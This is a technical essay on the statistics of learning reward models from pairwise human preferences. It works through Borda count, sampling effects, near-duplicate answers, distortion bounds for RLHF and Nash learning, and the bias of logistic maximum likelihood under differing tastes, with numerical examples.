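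The deviations can have a skewed distribution, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. Response noise is not a problem either, because the Gumbel terms of the logistic model are also independent and identically distributed, and we can include them in ε.

Independence is a demanding assumption, though, because it means that knowing how much someone likes one long answer doesn't help predict how much they like another. The assumption fails for anyone who cares about length, tone or political slant. The requirement of identical distributions also fails whenever some alternatives are more divisive than others, as in the earlier example, where the option was more divisive than the default. The theorem also guarantees only the order of the rewards, which is not enough to produce the right policy under a KL penalty.

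### Borda count averages ranks

The disagreement is easiest to explain without response noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count of a is then the average, over people, of the share of alternatives each person likes less than a, counting ties as half. Borda count therefore averages a's position in each person's ranking, while mean utility averages each person's utility for a. A position always lies between 0 and 1, so someone who would be ruined by the alternative they rank last lowers its Borda count no more than someone who also ranks it last but finds it only slightly dull.

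Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. As in the example of the option and the default, a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with much more at stake. The researchers don't treat this as proof that the mean is always better, since serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

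They also ran a simulation in which the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values a number a below 0.8 at exactly a. A number a from 0.8 up is worth either 2a or 0, with equal probability, so its mean utility is also a. The alternative with the highest mean utility is therefore 1. Its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of 0.45, because half the time it loses to everything below 0.8. The numbers just under 0.8 have the highest Borda counts, close to 0.9. Ordinary preference learning fitted utilities that closely followed Borda count and differed from the mean utilities.

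Majorities can be right about every pair and Borda count can still be wrong. In another example from the same paper, people answer without noise and have these utilities:

- Alternative a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest.
- Alternative b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and the 10% who give it 1 all give a zero.
- Alternative c is worth 2 to everybody.

The mean utilities of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2. Most people prefer a to b (60%), a to c (60%) and b to c (90%), so each majority favours the alternative with the higher mean. But a's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 and b's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The fitted rewards rank b first because it beats c so often. This result doesn't depend on the absence of noise, since the logistic model gives nearly the same shares when all the utilities are multiplied by ten.

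Voting theorists call an alternative like a, which beats every other head-to-head, a Condorcet winner. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select a Condorcet winner as one of the known defects that reward modelling inherits from Borda count. Other rules that use only choice probabilities would select a here. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give an alternative points for its position in each person's ranking, only Borda count can be computed from choice probabilities alone.

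### The medium-length summary

Shirali and colleagues give an example with logistic response noise. Three types of reader, equally common, judge summaries of three lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Type A picks a medium summary over a long one with probability σ(−3) = 4.7%, while types B and C each do so with probability σ(1) = 73.1%. The average is 50.3%. Medium also beats short with an average probability of 50.3%, by the same calculation with A and B exchanged. Short and long tie, so medium has the highest Borda count, although it has the lowest mean utility. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity, because medium length is the favourite only of type C, whose preference is weak.

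The margin in this example is so small that it would take about 100,000 answers for the expected share to be two standard errors from a half. The fitted reward of the medium summary is only 0.013 higher than that of the others, when it should be 0.333 lower, so a developer who kept the model close to its reference policy would see little change in length. But this depends on the numbers chosen. If types A and B valued their favourite length at 10 and everyone valued medium at 2, medium would win 58.7% of its comparisons against either alternative, even though its mean utility would be 2 and theirs 3.33.

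### The ranking depends on which pairs people saw

Unlike mean utility, Borda count depends on how a researcher samples pairs, because μ determines each response's opponents. Shirali and colleagues demonstrate this with two equally common types and three responses. Type A gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The means are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best.

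The second response narrowly beats the first in a direct comparison, with 50.2% of answers. But the first beats the third with 57.5% of answers, while the second beats the third with only 52.0%. This difference matters more when the third response appears more often in the data. If the first two appear equally often, the second has the highest Borda count when the third makes up 2% of the draws, and the first has the highest when the third makes up 4%. The ranking changes at about 3.7%, and the first response stays ahead when all three are equally common. People's preferences are the same throughout, and unlimited data would not stop the ranking from depending on how often the third response appears.

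The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. If everyone's choices in this example are twice as noisy and all three responses are equally common, the second response ranks first again. Here too, more noise makes the choices a better guide to mean utility.

To see whether such reversals occur with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with no party (7%), and inferred each group's rewards from how often its members chose each option. The mean reward was highest for "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and people with no party ranked second. With uniform sampling, Borda count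 put the third option first, although every group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed the Borda winner.

They repeated the exercise for 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. For 306 (20%), changing the sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough.

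These figures are suggestive, but survey respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, and the pairwise choice probabilities come from a model fitted to those picks. The exercise also treats each political group as if all its members had the same rewards. If Republicans disagree among themselves, the reward inferred for them has the same defect that the exercise is meant to expose, and so does the mean computed from it.

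If everyone had the same utilities and followed the logistic model, reweighting the pairs would not change the limit of the fitted rewards. An analyst can therefore test this assumption by refitting the reward model with different weights on the pairs. If the rewards move by more than sampling error can explain, one logistic utility function does not describe the answers. If they don't move, the assumption may still be false and the ranking may still be wrong.

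### Near-duplicate answers

Language models write many of the answers that annotators compare, and these answers are often near-copies of one another. Adding copies of an alternative has the same effect as sampling it more often. In the example where a had the higher mean but b had the higher Borda count, suppose we add two near-copies of a to the data. Then b is compared with three alternatives that beat it, and its Borda count falls to 0.52, while a's falls only to 0.54, so a now ranks first. Adding copies of the weak alternative c would instead increase b's lead.

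Procaccia and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if adding an alternative close enough to an existing one changes every fitted reward by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two near-copies nearly equal rewards. They prove that regularized maximum likelihood fails this test, assuming that each person's utility changes smoothly with an answer's features and that the data match the true choice probabilities, with no sampling error.

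To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each alternative by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other alternative in the data. For three answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last answer appears at (0.9,1), it and the original together have a weight of 0.42, and the other two weights drop only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The likelihood then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both alternatives. They prove that this weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones.

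Procaccia and colleagues tried both estimators on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original dataset, the standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions that mention romance. On a version with added near-copies, or clones, it gave the highest average reward to those that mention art. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets. Procaccia and colleagues built the case to show the problem, and they say that it doesn't indicate how common clones are in practice.

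The weighted rewards still rank alternatives by a Borda count, but the opponents now represent an even spread over the space of possible answers rather than whatever was in the dataset. This makes the result stable but no closer to mean utility. In the summary-length example, medium would still win even if the three lengths were evenly spaced. The analyst must also decide what the space of possible answers is and how to measure distance in it.

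### How much mean utility can be lost

A wrong ranking may reduce mean utility by a little or a lot. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest mean utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the mean utility of the policy that a method produces from unlimited data, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the highest possible mean utility for every population, and a distortion of 3 means that for some population it achieves only a third of that.

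Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks x over y with probability σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y))). Gölz and colleagues call κ the temperature, but unlike temperature in physics, a higher κ means less noise. It can be read as the largest possible utility gap, measured in the units of the logistic model. If someone with the strongest possible preference picks the better alternative 99% of the time, κ is log 99, or about 4.6. At low κ, every comparison falls on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, so differences in people's preferences can cause little error in the estimate.

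Even the best method has a distortion above 1. When each person answers one question and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and κ, so it measures how much the curve flattens. The proof uses a population in which a small minority has utility 1 for one special alternative and 0 for all others, while the majority has utility 0 for the special alternative and a tiny utility for each of the others. At κ = log 99, the minority could be 2.3% of people and the majority's tiny utility could be 0.01. Every choice probability is then one half, so no method can tell from anonymous data which alternative is special. The special alternative has a mean utility of 0.023 and the others have 0.0098, and the ratio between them, 2.34, measures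 how much mean utility can be lost by not being able to identify it.

If each person answers several questions, a method could use the pattern of that person's answers. The bound still applies to any method, such as Borda count, that rarely selects an alternative that loses to all the others.

Without a KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most D(κ)² and that it exceeds D(κ) for some populations. As κ grows, D(κ) approaches κ/2, while the distortion of Borda count is at least about κ.

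| κ | Chance that the strongest preference prevails | Best possible distortion | Borda count, at least | Borda count, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse, with a distortion that grows at least exponentially in κ. The proof uses a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the reference model produces. One example has κ = 10 and three alternatives, a, b and c. Nearly everyone gives them utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, but 0.02% of people give them 0, 1 and 0. If almost all the comparisons are between c and either a or b, the rewards of a and b depend on how often each one beats c. The majority almost never picks either, so the minority determines which reward is higher. Alternative a wins 0.022% of the time and b wins 0.025%,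 so b gets the higher reward.

This does no harm if the policy can choose c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and splits its probability equally between a and b. With a KL limit of log 2, the policy can move nearly all its probability to a or b, but not to c. RLHF chooses b, whose mean utility is 0.0002, over a, whose mean utility is 0.1, and the distortion is about 500. This construction would not work if the compared answers came from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues did not determine how bad RLHF can be in that case. They show that the distortion has no upper limit at any κ if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. They note that the LM Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, fits the same model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

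### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, reaches the best possible distortion. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting rewards. Both policies must stay within the permitted KL divergence of the reference model, and a policy wins when people prefer its answer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no permitted policy beats on average. Without the KL constraint, this policy is the maximal lottery of voting theory.

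Its guarantee follows from a bound on the logistic curve. Let ℓ be the average slope of the curve between 0 and κ. For positive gaps the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of 1/4, and for negative gaps down to −κ it lies below a line of slope ℓ. Since utilities are never negative and ℓ is at most 1/4, averaging over people gives

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ κ · (ū(x)/4 − ℓ · ū(y)).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest mean utility. If we substitute the Nash policy for x and the best policy for y, the left side of the inequality is at least zero. The best mean utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(κ) times that of the Nash policy. This holds for every reference model, every KL limit and every way of sampling pairs, as long as each pair appears in the data. The proof for Borda count needs the inequality twice,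 which produces the square.

Nash learning also picks the best response in the example where sampling reversed the Borda ranking, because the second response beats both others head-to-head however often each appears. In the summary example, though, it picks the medium-length summary, as Borda count does, because medium narrowly wins both of its comparisons. The loss is a factor of 1.33. Dividing the utilities by 4 to fit the range from 0 to 1 gives κ = 4, for which the loss is guaranteed to be at most a factor of 2.07.

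All these figures are worst cases over populations chosen to make a method do badly, so they are a poor guide to the loss on an ordinary dataset. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable guarantee. The ratio also depends on where zero utility lies, which can't be inferred from choices. In the population where no method could find the special alternative, adding 1 to everybody's utilities wouldn't change their answers, but the ratio would shrink from 2.34 to 1.01. The difference in mean utility would still be 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

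## The asymptotic bias of maximum likelihood with linear utilities

When alternatives share features, the fitted utility function has only one coefficient per feature, so it usually can't reproduce how often each alternative wins. Logistic maximum likelihood instead makes the model match the average of each feature among the chosen alternatives. If feature differences follow a normal distribution, the estimate converges to a weighted mean of people's utility vectors, with smaller weights for people with stronger preferences. This mean can point in a different direction from the unweighted mean β̄.

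### What the fitted vector has to match

Let Y be 1 if a person picks the first alternative in a pair and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the vector b that maximises

E[Y · log σ(X·b) + (1 − Y) · log(1 − σ(X·b))].

The derivative of this expression with respect to b is E[(Y − σ(X·b)) X], and it must be zero at the maximum. For a given X, the average of Y is the choice probability. If people's tastes are independent of the pairs they see, the condition becomes

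E[σ(X·b) X] = E[σ(X·β) X],

where the right side averages over people as well as pairs. This is the population moment equation.

If one of the features is length, the equation requires the fitted model to predict correctly how much longer the chosen answers are than the rejected ones, on average. Each feature adds one such requirement, so with ten features, ten averages determine the ten fitted weights, and nothing else in the answers affects the limit. The rule that fitted wins equal observed wins is the special case in which every alternative has its own feature.

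If everybody has the utility vector β̄, then b = β̄ solves the equation. If people differ, the choice probability is an average of many logistic curves, which is generally not a logistic curve itself, so no b fits every pair. *Double-estimation-friendly inference for high-dimensional misspecified models* (2019) summarises a result of Huber (1967) and White (1982): when the model is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the member of the fitted family that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. This divergence compares choice probabilities, and the vector that predicts them best need not have the direction of β̄, even though statisticians usually take the result as reassurance that a roughly correct model is still useful.

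### The limit is a weighted mean

To solve the moment equation, we need to know how the feature differences are distributed. Suppose each component of X is an independent standard normal variable. We can then use Stein's lemma, which appears in *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals* (2017) in the form

E[g(X) X] = E[∇g(X)].

Here g is any sufficiently smooth function and ∇g is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. With a single feature, the lemma is just integration by parts. The standard normal density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −x·φ(x), so

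∫ g(x)·x·φ(x) dx = −∫ g(x)·φ′(x) dx = ∫ g′(x)·φ(x) dx.

On the left side of the moment equation, g(X) is σ(X·b). By the chain rule its slopes are σ′(X·b)·b, and since b is the same for every pair, it comes out of the average. This leaves E[σ′(X·b)]·b. The same steps work on the right side for each person separately, with β in place of b. Averaging over people then gives

E[σ′(X·b)] · b = E[w(β) β], where w(β) = E_X[σ′(X·β)].

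The factor in front of b is a positive number, so b points in the same direction as E[w(β) β]. This is Proposition 1 of Aouad and colleagues.

The features don't have to be independent. If X is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, Stein's lemma puts a factor of Σ on both sides, and the two factors cancel. The weight then depends only on s² = β·Σβ, the variance of the person's utility gap X·β. We can read s as the typical size of that gap across the pairs in the data.

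Replacing β by β̄ + ε shows where the bias comes from:

E[w(β) β] = E[w(β)] · β̄ + E[(w(β) − E[w(β)]) · ε].

The first term points in the direction of β̄. The second is the covariance between people's weights and their taste deviations. Unless this covariance is zero or parallel to β̄, the estimate points in a different direction from the mean.

### How much each person counts

The slope σ′ is 0.25 at a tie, 0.105 at a utility gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. A person's weight is their average slope over all the pairs, so people for whom many pairs are nearly tied get more weight than people who are nearly certain about most pairs.

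The exact weight has no simple formula, but there is a good approximation. If Z is a standard normal variable, the average of σ(a + sZ) is close to σ(a / √(1 + πs²/8)), a shortcut that machine learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh also use. Taking the slope at a = 0 gives

w ≈ 1 / (4 · √(1 + πs²/8)).

| Typical utility gap s | How often the person picks what they prefer | Approximate weight | Exact weight | Exact weight times s |
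|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.239 | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.212 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.365 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.389 |

Someone with s = 8 therefore counts less than a quarter as much per unit of utility as someone with s = 1. The approximation is off by at most about 3% in this table, and it becomes exact for very small and very large s.

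### Strong preferences are capped, not ignored

The last column of the table shows the length of a person's contribution, w(β)β, when the features are independent with variance 1. It rises with s but levels off. For large s, only pairs with a utility gap near zero add much to the average slope, and the share of such pairs falls in proportion to 1/s. The weight is therefore close to 0.399/s, where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal density at zero. Since β has length s, the length of the contribution approaches 0.399 as s grows.

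In their October 2025 preprint, Aouad and colleagues describe this contribution as tending to zero as preferences become very strong. The weight does tend to zero, but the weight times the vector does not. In the lay summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they correctly say that the standard approach gives "too little influence" to strong preferences.

The cap doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Each person contributes E[σ(X·β) X] to the moment equation. Once a person always picks the alternative they prefer, σ(X·β) is either 0 or 1. Stronger preferences then can't change their answers, but those answers still count in the equation.

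The 70/30 population shows the effect of the cap on a single feature. A thousand extra words have a utility of 1 for the majority and −3 for the minority, so the mean is −0.2. If the length differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a thousand words, the majority contributes 0.7 × 0.207 = 0.145 in favour of length and the minority contributes 0.3 × 3 × 0.115 = 0.103 against it. The fitted weight therefore converges to about +0.17, which has the opposite sign to the mean, an angular error of 180°. Even if the minority's utility were minus a million, its contribution would be at most 0.3 × 0.399 = 0.120, and the fitted weight would still be positive.

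A larger minority can still outweigh the majority. If 40% of people dislike long answers and everyone else gains 1 unit from them, the mean turns negative once the 40% lose more than 1.5 units each, and the fitted weight turns negative once they lose more than about 2.1. The weight stays negative however much more they lose, so very strong preferences do not drop out of the estimate. With everyone else still at +1, any group of more than 34% of the population can make the fitted weight negative if its members dislike long answers enough.

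### Two types of people and a wrong direction

With several features, the estimate can be wrong even when the disagreement is balanced. Aouad and colleagues use a population with two equally common types, whose utility vectors are (2, −1) and (0, 1). If the first feature is clarity and the second is humour, type A cares a lot about clarity and dislikes jokes, while type B likes jokes and doesn't care about clarity. The mean utility vector is (1, 0), so people want clarity on average, and their views on humour cancel out.

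The taste deviations, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are equally likely and opposite, so joint symmetry holds. Aouad and colleagues prove that the limit of maximum likelihood still points in a different direction from (1, 0), and the weights show how large the difference is.

With independent standard normal feature differences, type A has s = √5 = 2.24 and type B has s = 1. By the approximation, their weights are 0.145 and 0.212, and

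0.145 · (2, −1) + 0.212 · (0, 1) = (0.290, 0.067).

This vector is 12.9° from (1, 0). Computing the weights by numerical integration gives 13.0°, and the fitted vector converges to about (0.62, 0.14).

Type A dislikes jokes exactly as much as type B likes them. But type A also cares about clarity, which makes its utility gaps larger and its answers more certain. Maximum likelihood therefore gives less weight to all of type A's preferences, including its dislike of jokes. So the fitted reward increases with humour even though the population is neutral about jokes on average, and a language model trained on that reward would joke more.

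For example, suppose the first answer in a pair is slightly less clear than the second but much funnier, with X = (−0.2, 1). Its mean utility is 0.2 lower. Type A picks it 19.8% of the time and type B 73.1%, so 46.4% of choices favour it. The fitted model predicts 50.5% and ranks it above the second. Because the feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, an error of 13° misorders about one pair in fourteen. With two equally common types, the majority of choices always favours the answer with the higher mean utility, so the estimator causes all of these misorderings.

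If nobody cared about humour, its fitted weight would be zero. *Double-estimation-friendly inference for high-dimensional misspecified models* contains a general version of this result. Suppose a feature has no effect on the answers once the other features are known, and its expected value given those features is a linear function of them, as it is for normal variables. Its coefficient then converges to zero even if the fitted model is badly wrong, as long as the limit is unique. A clearly non-zero weight on humour is therefore good evidence that some people care about it, but not that people like it on average.

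### Why more disagreement makes it worse

The error depends on how different the answers in a pair are. If all feature differences in this example were half as large, both types would answer less consistently, their weights would be closer together, and the error would fall from 13° to 5°. If the differences were very large, everybody would answer almost without noise. The weights would then be proportional to 1/s, so every person would contribute a vector of the same length. The estimate would have the direction of

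(2, −1)/√5 + (0, 1) = (0.894, 0.553),

which is 32° from the mean. When response noise disappears, maximum likelihood thus averages the directions of people's utility vectors and loses their lengths.

Stronger disagreement has a similar effect. Let the taste deviations be c·(1, −1) and −c·(1, −1), so the two types have utility vectors (1 + c, −c) and (1 − c, c). The mean is (1, 0) for every c.

| c | Utility vectors | Angular error |
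|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 4° |
| 1 | (2, −1) and (0, 1) | 13° |
| 2 | (3, −2) and (−1, 2) | 28° |
| 5 | (6, −5) and (−4, 5) | 41° |
| 10 | (11, −10) and (−9, 10) | 44° |

The error approaches 45°. To see why, split the mean into a part along the axis of disagreement and a part at right angles to it:

(1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5).

The part of the mean along the axis makes one type's utility vector slightly longer and the other's slightly shorter. When c is large, each type's contribution has reached its cap of 0.399 whatever the length of its vector, so this part of the mean disappears from the estimate. The part at right angles to the axis tilts both types' vectors toward the same side. The two types' opposing contributions cancel and leave only this tilt, so the estimate points along (1, 1), which is 45° from (1, 0). At this angle, the fitted utility function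 misorders one pair in four.

The same argument works for any axis. If the mean lay only 10° from the axis of disagreement, nearly all of the mean would be lost, and the error would approach 80°. The error stays below 90° as long as the deviations are jointly symmetric and the feature differences are standard normal, because a person and their mirror image together contribute something positive along the mean. Without symmetry this limit doesn't hold, as the 70/30 population shows.

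The estimate also shrinks as disagreement grows. In the two-type example, its length falls roughly as 0.8/c, so at c = 10 it is 0.08, although the mean utility vector still has length 1. Strong, balanced disagreement therefore looks much like indifference in the fitted model.

### Changing the link function does not help

The problem comes from the curvature of the logistic function, which is used here as the (inverse) link function that turns a fitted utility gap into a predicted choice probability. With normal feature differences, replacing it with one of the other standard link functions gives the same direction or very nearly the same one.

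The simplest alternative is to fit a straight line by least squares, with answers coded as 0 or 1. With unlimited data, the coefficients converge to Σ⁻¹·E[YX]. By Stein's lemma, E[YX] equals Σ·E[w(β) β], so the limit is E[w(β) β]. In the example with clarity and humour, this is (0.141, 0.033), which has the same direction as the logistic limit and is about 4.4 times shorter. Least squares doesn't recover the mean because people's choice probabilities aren't linear in X.

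Average-derivative estimators avoid choosing a curve. They estimate the choice probability as a flexible function of X and then average its slopes over the pairs in the data. For each person, the slopes at X are σ′(X·β)·β, and averaging over pairs and people gives E[w(β) β] again. This holds even if the feature differences aren't normal, as long as they vary continuously and are independent of people's tastes. The slopes at X = 0 identify the mean, as the analysis of near-ties showed, but averaging over all pairs includes the flatter slopes further from zero, where people with strong preferences are nearly certain of their choices.

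Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems*, prove a more general result. They consider every estimator that minimises

E[Ψ(X·b) − Y · (X·b)]

for some smooth function Ψ. Logistic maximum likelihood is the case Ψ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), and least squares is the case Ψ(t) = t²/2. If X is normal with mean zero, all these estimators converge to multiples of the least-squares limit. At the minimum, E[YX] must equal E[Ψ′(X·b) X], and Stein's lemma turns the second expression into a positive multiple of Σb, assuming that Ψ is convex. The answers enter only through E[YX], so the choice of Ψ can change the length of b but not its direction.

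Erdogdu and colleagues credit the logistic case of this relationship to Ronald Fisher in the 1930s and a broader version to David Brillinger. Brillinger assumed a single-index model, in which the features affect the answer only through one weighted sum. That assumption fails for a population with several utility vectors, but the proof by Erdogdu and colleagues doesn't need it, because it makes no assumption about how answers depend on features. Under a single-index model, the estimators share the direction of the true weights. In a mixed population, they still agree with each other, but on the direction of E[w(β) β], so comparing their results doesn't test for bias.

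Feature differences in real data are not exactly normal. For a wide class of other distributions, Erdogdu and colleagues show that each coefficient of the estimate is within roughly 1/p of a fixed multiple of the corresponding least-squares coefficient, where p is the number of features. They wanted a faster method, because least squares takes much less computation than a logistic fit when there are millions of observations. For reward models with thousands of features, the result suggests replacing the logistic loss with squared error would change the ranking of answers very little.

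Probit is slightly different. It replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its likelihood doesn't have the form that Erdogdu and colleagues study. Its moment equation contains an extra factor:

E[λ(X·b) · (Y − Φ(X·b)) · X] = 0, where λ(t) = φ(t) / (Φ(t) · (1 − Φ(t))).

The argument above would apply unchanged if λ were constant, but λ rises slowly as t moves away from zero, so probit gives somewhat more weight to pairs for which it predicts a choice probability far from 1/2. This makes little difference in the example with clarity and humour, where the probit estimate converges to about (0.38, 0.09), an error of 13.3° compared with 13.0° for the logistic model. As disagreement grows and the fitted vector shrinks, λ becomes nearly constant over the data, and the probit error also approaches 45°.

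A penalty on large coefficients doesn't remove the bias either. Erdogdu and colleagues show that, when the features are normally distributed, a logistic fit with a squared penalty is a multiple of a least-squares fit with a rescaled squared penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the penalty shortens the fitted vector without turning it, so the error remains 13°. If the features are correlated, the penalty usually also turns the vector, but the amount depends on the correlations and the size of the penalty, not on where the mean lies.

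## When maximum likelihood still gets the direction right

When people differ, a logistic curve no longer fits their pooled answers. If the feature differences are normally distributed, a wrong curve by itself changes only the length of the estimate, not its direction. The direction goes wrong when people disagree more about some pairs than about others with the same gap in mean utility.

### A wrong curve leaves the direction intact

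Suppose the choice probability for a pair is G(X·β̄), where X·β̄ is the pair's mean utility gap and G is some increasing function. This is a single-index model. The analyst doesn't know G and fits a logistic curve instead. Brillinger showed in 1982 that least squares recovers the direction of β̄ in this model if the features are normal. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which maximum likelihood recovers it too in discrete choice models, and Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a general version.

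Li and Duan consider any estimator that minimises the average of a loss L(X·b, Y) that is convex in X·b, as the logistic loss is. They assume that a minimum exists and that conditional expectations are linear, meaning that for every vector b, the average of X·b among pairs with the same X·β̄ is a linear function of X·β̄. The second assumption holds for elliptical distributions such as the normal, where points of equal density form ellipses around the center.

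The proof is short if the feature differences average zero. Write T for the mean utility gap X·β̄ and take any candidate vector b. Among pairs with the same T, the average of X·b is kT for some number k. This remains true if we also know the answer Y, because Y depends on X only through T. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

E[L(X·b, Y) | T, Y] ≥ L(kT, Y).

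The right side is the loss of the vector kβ̄, so for every candidate b, some multiple of β̄ fits at least as well. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, that multiple fits strictly better unless b gives the same predictions. The best-fitting vector must therefore be a multiple of β̄. The moment equation now implies E[σ(kT) T] = E[G(T) T]. The right side is positive because G is increasing, and the left side has the same sign as k, so k is positive.

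*Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) gives an even shorter argument for least squares. It rotates the axes so that the first lies along β̄. Given the first coordinate, the others average zero, so they contribute nothing to E[YX].

*Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* (2023) cautions that the practical value of Li and Duan's result is unclear because the multiple k is unknown. Not knowing k matters only if one needs the coefficients themselves rather than just their direction. For binary answers and normal features, *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives the multiple explicitly.

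The requirement on the features is easy to violate. Suppose half of a population is indifferent to everything and the other half has the utility vector (4, 2), so the mean is (2, 1). A researcher shows them pairs that differ by one unit in exactly one feature. People pick the alternative with more of the first feature 74.1% of the time, and the one with more of the second 69.0% of the time. The logistic fit matches each share separately and converges to (1.05, 0.80), which is 11° from the mean. If the feature differences were normally distributed, the fit would have the right direction. Here, each weight depends on the response to a single utility gap, which for the second half of the population is 4 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so the first weight is underestimated by a larger proportion.

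### Why differing tastes usually break the premise

For a population with taste deviations ε, the choice probability is E[σ(X·β̄ + X·ε)]. It depends on the mean gap X·β̄ and on how X·ε varies across people. If V is the covariance matrix of people's utility vectors, the variance of X·ε is X·VX, which differs from pair to pair.

Suppose the mean utility vector for two features is (1, 1), and people's weights are independent and normal, with variance 1 for the first feature and 9 for the second. One extra unit of either feature raises mean utility by 1, but people choose the extra unit 69.7% of the time for the first feature and only 61.3% of the time for the second. The shares therefore depend on more than the mean gap, so Li and Duan's result doesn't apply. A logistic fit can account for the lower share only by giving the second feature a smaller weight.

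Ruud acknowledged that one of his assumptions is "too restrictive to be generally applicable" (quoted in Cramer, 2005, *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*).

### People who differ only in strength or reliability

The premise holds if everyone's utility vector points the same way. Let person i have the vector sᵢ·β̄, where every sᵢ is positive and their average is 1. The choice probability is then E[σ(s · X·β̄)], which increases with X·β̄. With elliptical features, maximum likelihood therefore recovers the direction of β̄ however much the sᵢ vary. The direction is the same whether a large sᵢ reflects strong feelings or careful answering.

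Every sᵢ must be positive. In the 70/30 population, everyone cares about the same feature, but with strengths of 1 and −3, and the fitted weight has the wrong sign.

Several statistical models treat annotators as differing in just this way, and estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give every item one true score and let each user perceive it with a personal amount of noise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a shared linear reward and multiply it by a scale that depends on information about the annotator, such as age. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, study language models that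 act as judges of other models. In their model, judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

σ(γₖ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where the scores s are common to all judges and the sensitivity γₖ is positive. They prove that the choice probabilities for each judge determine the scores up to a shift and a common scale, and that maximum likelihood recovers them.

Xu and colleagues also simulate what happens if the analyst ignores the sensitivities and pools the answers. As comparisons accumulate, the 95% confidence intervals shrink around a biased value, so they contain the true score less often. Pooling doesn't bias the rankings under their assumptions, although they conclude that it does. They draw pairs and judges uniformly, so the probability that i beats j increases with sᵢ − sⱼ. The Borda count then ranks the models by their true scores, and with unlimited data so does the pooled fit.

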